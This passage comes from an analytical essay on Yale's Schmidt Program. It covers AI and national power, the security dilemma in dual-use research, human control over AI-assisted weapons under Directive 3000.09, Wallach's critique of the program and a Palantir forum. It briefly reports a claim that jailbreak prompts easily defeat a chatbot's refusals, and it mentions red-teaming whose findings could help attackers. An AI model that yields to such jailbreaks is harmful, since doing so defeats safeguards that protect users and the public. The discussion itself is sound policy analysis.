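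His time at the WMD Commission is a reason for caution here, because the intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake over Iraq. Analysts who fear being surprised may be quicker to believe weak evidence of a rival's strength. His advice to analysts to challenge their assumptions partly guards against this.

Wittenstein then argued that some research looks the same whether its purpose is defense or attack. His example was the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems. The team's findings would also help an attacker, and another country could do the same work to break into American systems. Outsiders can't easily tell a laboratory's purpose, and Wittenstein said this ambiguity makes the international system volatile.

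Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another, which then takes precautions of its own. Wittenstein described it only from the American side, saying that when Microsoft and the United States do this research, "we know that it's defensive". Officials in Beijing don't know that, and they could say the same about their own laboratories. His argument therefore supports talks between the two countries more strongly than he suggested in the interview. The program's dialogue with Renmin University students was a small version of such talks, and Westad told Tang that it had been very open and fruitful.

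Finally, Wittenstein claimed that ethical rules are not enough. A company can train a chatbot to refuse illegal requests or hateful language, but he said it was "not difficult" to get around those limits with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them. He therefore put more emphasis on the "safety architecture" that protects the rules from people trying to subvert them.

### What Westad and Wittenstein asked in Taipei

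In Taipei, Wittenstein connected AI with the health of democracies more than with military strength. He called Taiwan "a case study" in how a country deals with technology and democracy. He asked Tang how a ministry under daily cyberattack finds time to look several years ahead. Tang credited, among other things, a home-trained model that drafts email replies and having one ministry do jobs that other governments divide among two or three.

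Westad thought it was right to visit Taiwan directly after Beijing because the students could see a very different society and approach to the same problems. He asked Tang about trends in disinformation from the mainland. Tang said the underlying story was always that democracy leads to chaos, and that the false claims of a rigged count in Taiwan's election were the newest version.

Near the end of the meeting, Westad asked its most skeptical question, whether a government's efforts to fight disinformation could become as much of a problem as the disinformation if its own messages narrowed what people see. Tang agreed that the temptation was real and said that Taiwan had therefore resisted ordering content taken down to solve the problem. Westad was asking about the harm a friendly, democratic government might do with its power over information, which doesn't fit the view that the program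 simply wants states to be stronger.

### Human analysts in 2023 and 2026

Wittenstein doubted that machines would replace intelligence analysts. He told The Politic that analysts need a deep understanding of global affairs, along with language, cultural and specialist expertise, and that a machine was "unlikely to replicate or replace" these. He expected people and machines to work as a team.

The point about language is now the most outdated, as Tang's 2024 remarks about scams across languages and cultures already suggested. Wittenstein's description of machines that win complex games but can't do first-grade math no longer fits the leading systems, which can do research-level mathematics.

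AI has also taken over some of the sorting and matching that military analysts used to do. In a video the software company Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the company's Maven Smart System. ABC 17 News reported that the software can identify potential military targets and pass them to military leaders to consider. Stanley said people previously did this work across eight or nine separate systems. Palantir had an interest in publishing the video, so it is better evidence of the software's purpose than of its accuracy.

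Wittenstein's view is more convincing as a claim about who is accountable for a judgment. A machine can now do much of the reading, translating and matching, but an official who receives its conclusion still needs someone to say how strong the evidence is. His example of an AI-assisted weapon shows how difficult that can become.

### The finger on the trigger

In Wittenstein's example, a person has a finger on the trigger, but AI has supplied everything that led up to the decision by analyzing the imagery, recognizing a face and a voice, and locating the target. The person can still hold fire, but if they have no real ability to understand or question the analysis in real time, "it may not matter whether you're on the button or not".

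He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He said that, in theory, they might distinguish soldiers from civilians better than a person can and so reduce collateral damage. But he feared that other countries would not share that aim, or would deliberately target a school or a hospital. He pointed to Russia's atrocities in Ukraine, committed without autonomous weapons, as a reason to expect that Russia would use such weapons indiscriminately.

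The trigger example is hard to reconcile with his description of AI as a neutral tool. The danger arises even though nobody in the example has bad intentions, because the user can't check the system's conclusions.

Wittenstein said the US Defense Department calls this the question of "meaningful human control". The department's main rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for repeating the judgment clause from its 2012 predecessor without clearing up its ambiguities.

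The difference is small in conversation but matters in diplomacy. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the judgment phrase a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks and wrote that changing it would have been very significant. Wittenstein therefore credited the Pentagon with wording that its diplomats had avoided. Other officials may have used that wording informally, but the directive sets a different standard.

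The directive is also less strict about his example than he is. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. If AI finds, tracks, identifies and prioritizes potential targets but an operator keeps control of the decision to select one, the weapon is semi-autonomous. On a plain reading, Wittenstein's weapon is semi-autonomous, so it would not need the special approval that three senior officials must give most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

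David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, makes much the same distinction. He told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical difference is between AI "supporting the kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI controlling it. Wittenstein argues that support can turn into control without anyone changing the procedure. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes how this could happen. People tend to trust automated advice too much (automation bias), and they may not be able to see how a system reached its recommendation.

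The directive partly addresses this problem. It calls for data sources and technologies that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. But those personnel need not include the person who fires the weapon, and the directive doesn't require that anyone be able to question the analysis before the weapon fires. It also covers only weapon systems, so software that just recommends targets might be exempt, depending on how the department classifies it.

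These rules may already have changed. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). One critic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise Pentagon directives without congressional approval.

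Wittenstein's example has since become a mainstream concern. Witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control when AI identifies targets and shortens the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### Wallach's objection

Wallach made his case in February 2022, before the program opened. As a graduate student he had taken part in the 1969 strike at Harvard, where protesters accused the university of complicity in the Vietnam War. He saw the Yale gift as a step toward a similar alliance of military, industry and university, with the technology industry added.

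Wallach's argument was partly about Schmidt, the donor. He argued that *The Age of A.I.*, Schmidt's book with Kissinger and Huttenlocher, and the report of Schmidt's national AI commission encouraged the weaponization of AI and a new Cold War with China. He also accused Schmidt of seeking defense contracts for companies in which he had a financial interest. Wallach doubted that China wanted a Cold War and thought it would rather dominate the world economy.

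He also objected to the name. Yale could have called the program "International Cooperation", "International Security" or even "National Security", he wrote, and its choice of "National Power" made the ideology clear. A country can become more secure through an agreement that also makes its rival more secure, whereas national power is easier to understand as something one country gains at another's expense. But the name is weak evidence of what happens in a classroom, since people can study power without wanting more of it. The course that followed covers AI ethics, safety and governance as well as conflict with China.

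Wallach raised his concern with Wittenstein in a Zoom call. Wittenstein assured him that the program needed critical perspectives to meet the aim of the grant. Wallach replied in print, "We'll see." He thought including such perspectives would secure a minimum of academic integrity, but warned that institutions commonly co-opt and marginalize their critics.

Wallach's warning is hard to test because he would be right if the program invited no critics, and could say it had co-opted them if it did. It would help to know whether critics choose readings and speakers or control any of the money, but there is no public information about this. The Digital Ethics Workshop with Floridi is evidence that the program included other perspectives, though a workshop on ethics isn't necessarily critical of the donors.

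Wallach and Wittenstein agree on more than the article suggests. Wallach used his strongest language, "the height of human immorality", for the idea that people should surrender to the judgments of machines they can't understand. Wittenstein warned about the same thing in his trigger example. They disagree about whether competition between states is a fact that students must prepare for or a story that wealthy people in technology tell in their own interest. Wallach insisted that nothing technological is inevitable, while Wittenstein said of more destabilizing warfare, "this is the future that we're headed for".

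### The Palantir forum

In April 2026 the Jackson School and the Palantir Foundation held a forum called "National Power and Purpose in the Age of AI". Palantir sells data software, including the Maven system, to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Alex Bronzini-Vender, who attended, wrote in New York Magazine that Wittenstein, the Schmidt Program's director, organized the forum. Its title included the program's central phrase, "national power", though the school was the co-host and the forum was not formally a Schmidt Program event.

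The organizers gave the forum little publicity. Bronzini-Vender recognized two guests with ties to the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, and sat beside an employee of a large New York bank whose boss had sent her. A small group of Wittenstein's undergraduates also attended, some because they hoped for jobs at Palantir and others because the topic interested them. One student guessed that the organizers had invited them because they were "not going to protest". The article also includes a statement from Wittenstein about the invitations.

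Wittenstein opened by saying that "hyperpartisan politics" made it necessary to hold more gatherings that "foster intellectual diversity", on campus and elsewhere. He had promised Wallach something similar four years earlier. A quiet event with a selected audience is a poor way to keep that promise, because the people most likely to object to Palantir had little chance of hearing about it.

Some of the speakers, however, criticized the government's treatment of the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk. They included Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Timothy Haugh, the retired general who led the National Security Agency. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the government would not use the company's models for autonomous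 weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

This criticism counts against the idea that the forum existed to promote state power. It is weaker evidence against Wallach's complaint, which was about the alliance between technology companies, the military and universities. People in that alliance can disagree sharply about how the government should treat a company without questioning whether the alliance belongs on a campus.

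The speakers' opinions also aren't necessarily the program's. Haugh's tie to the Jackson School was through the Blue Center, Yale Alumni Magazine reported. Wittenstein's documented contribution to the discussion was a question about regulatory "red lines", the limits that AI companies or governments should not cross. The question fits his interest in safeguards but doesn't show where he would draw those lines.

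That same month, Palantir posted a 22-point manifesto based on a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. It covered subjects from reinstating the military draft to Silicon Valley's moral duty to help defend the United States, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Wittenstein has made the much narrower claim that government needs the knowledge held by private companies, and co-hosting an event with a company's foundation doesn't commit him to the company's politics.

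The forum is evidence that Wittenstein was willing to share a platform with a defense contractor's foundation and that the organizers didn't try hard to attract a wide audience, but one event isn't enough to show that Palantir or the Schmidts influence what he teaches. Testing that would require comparing the program's guests and reading lists over several years to see how often they include people who, like Wallach, think universities should keep their distance from this work.
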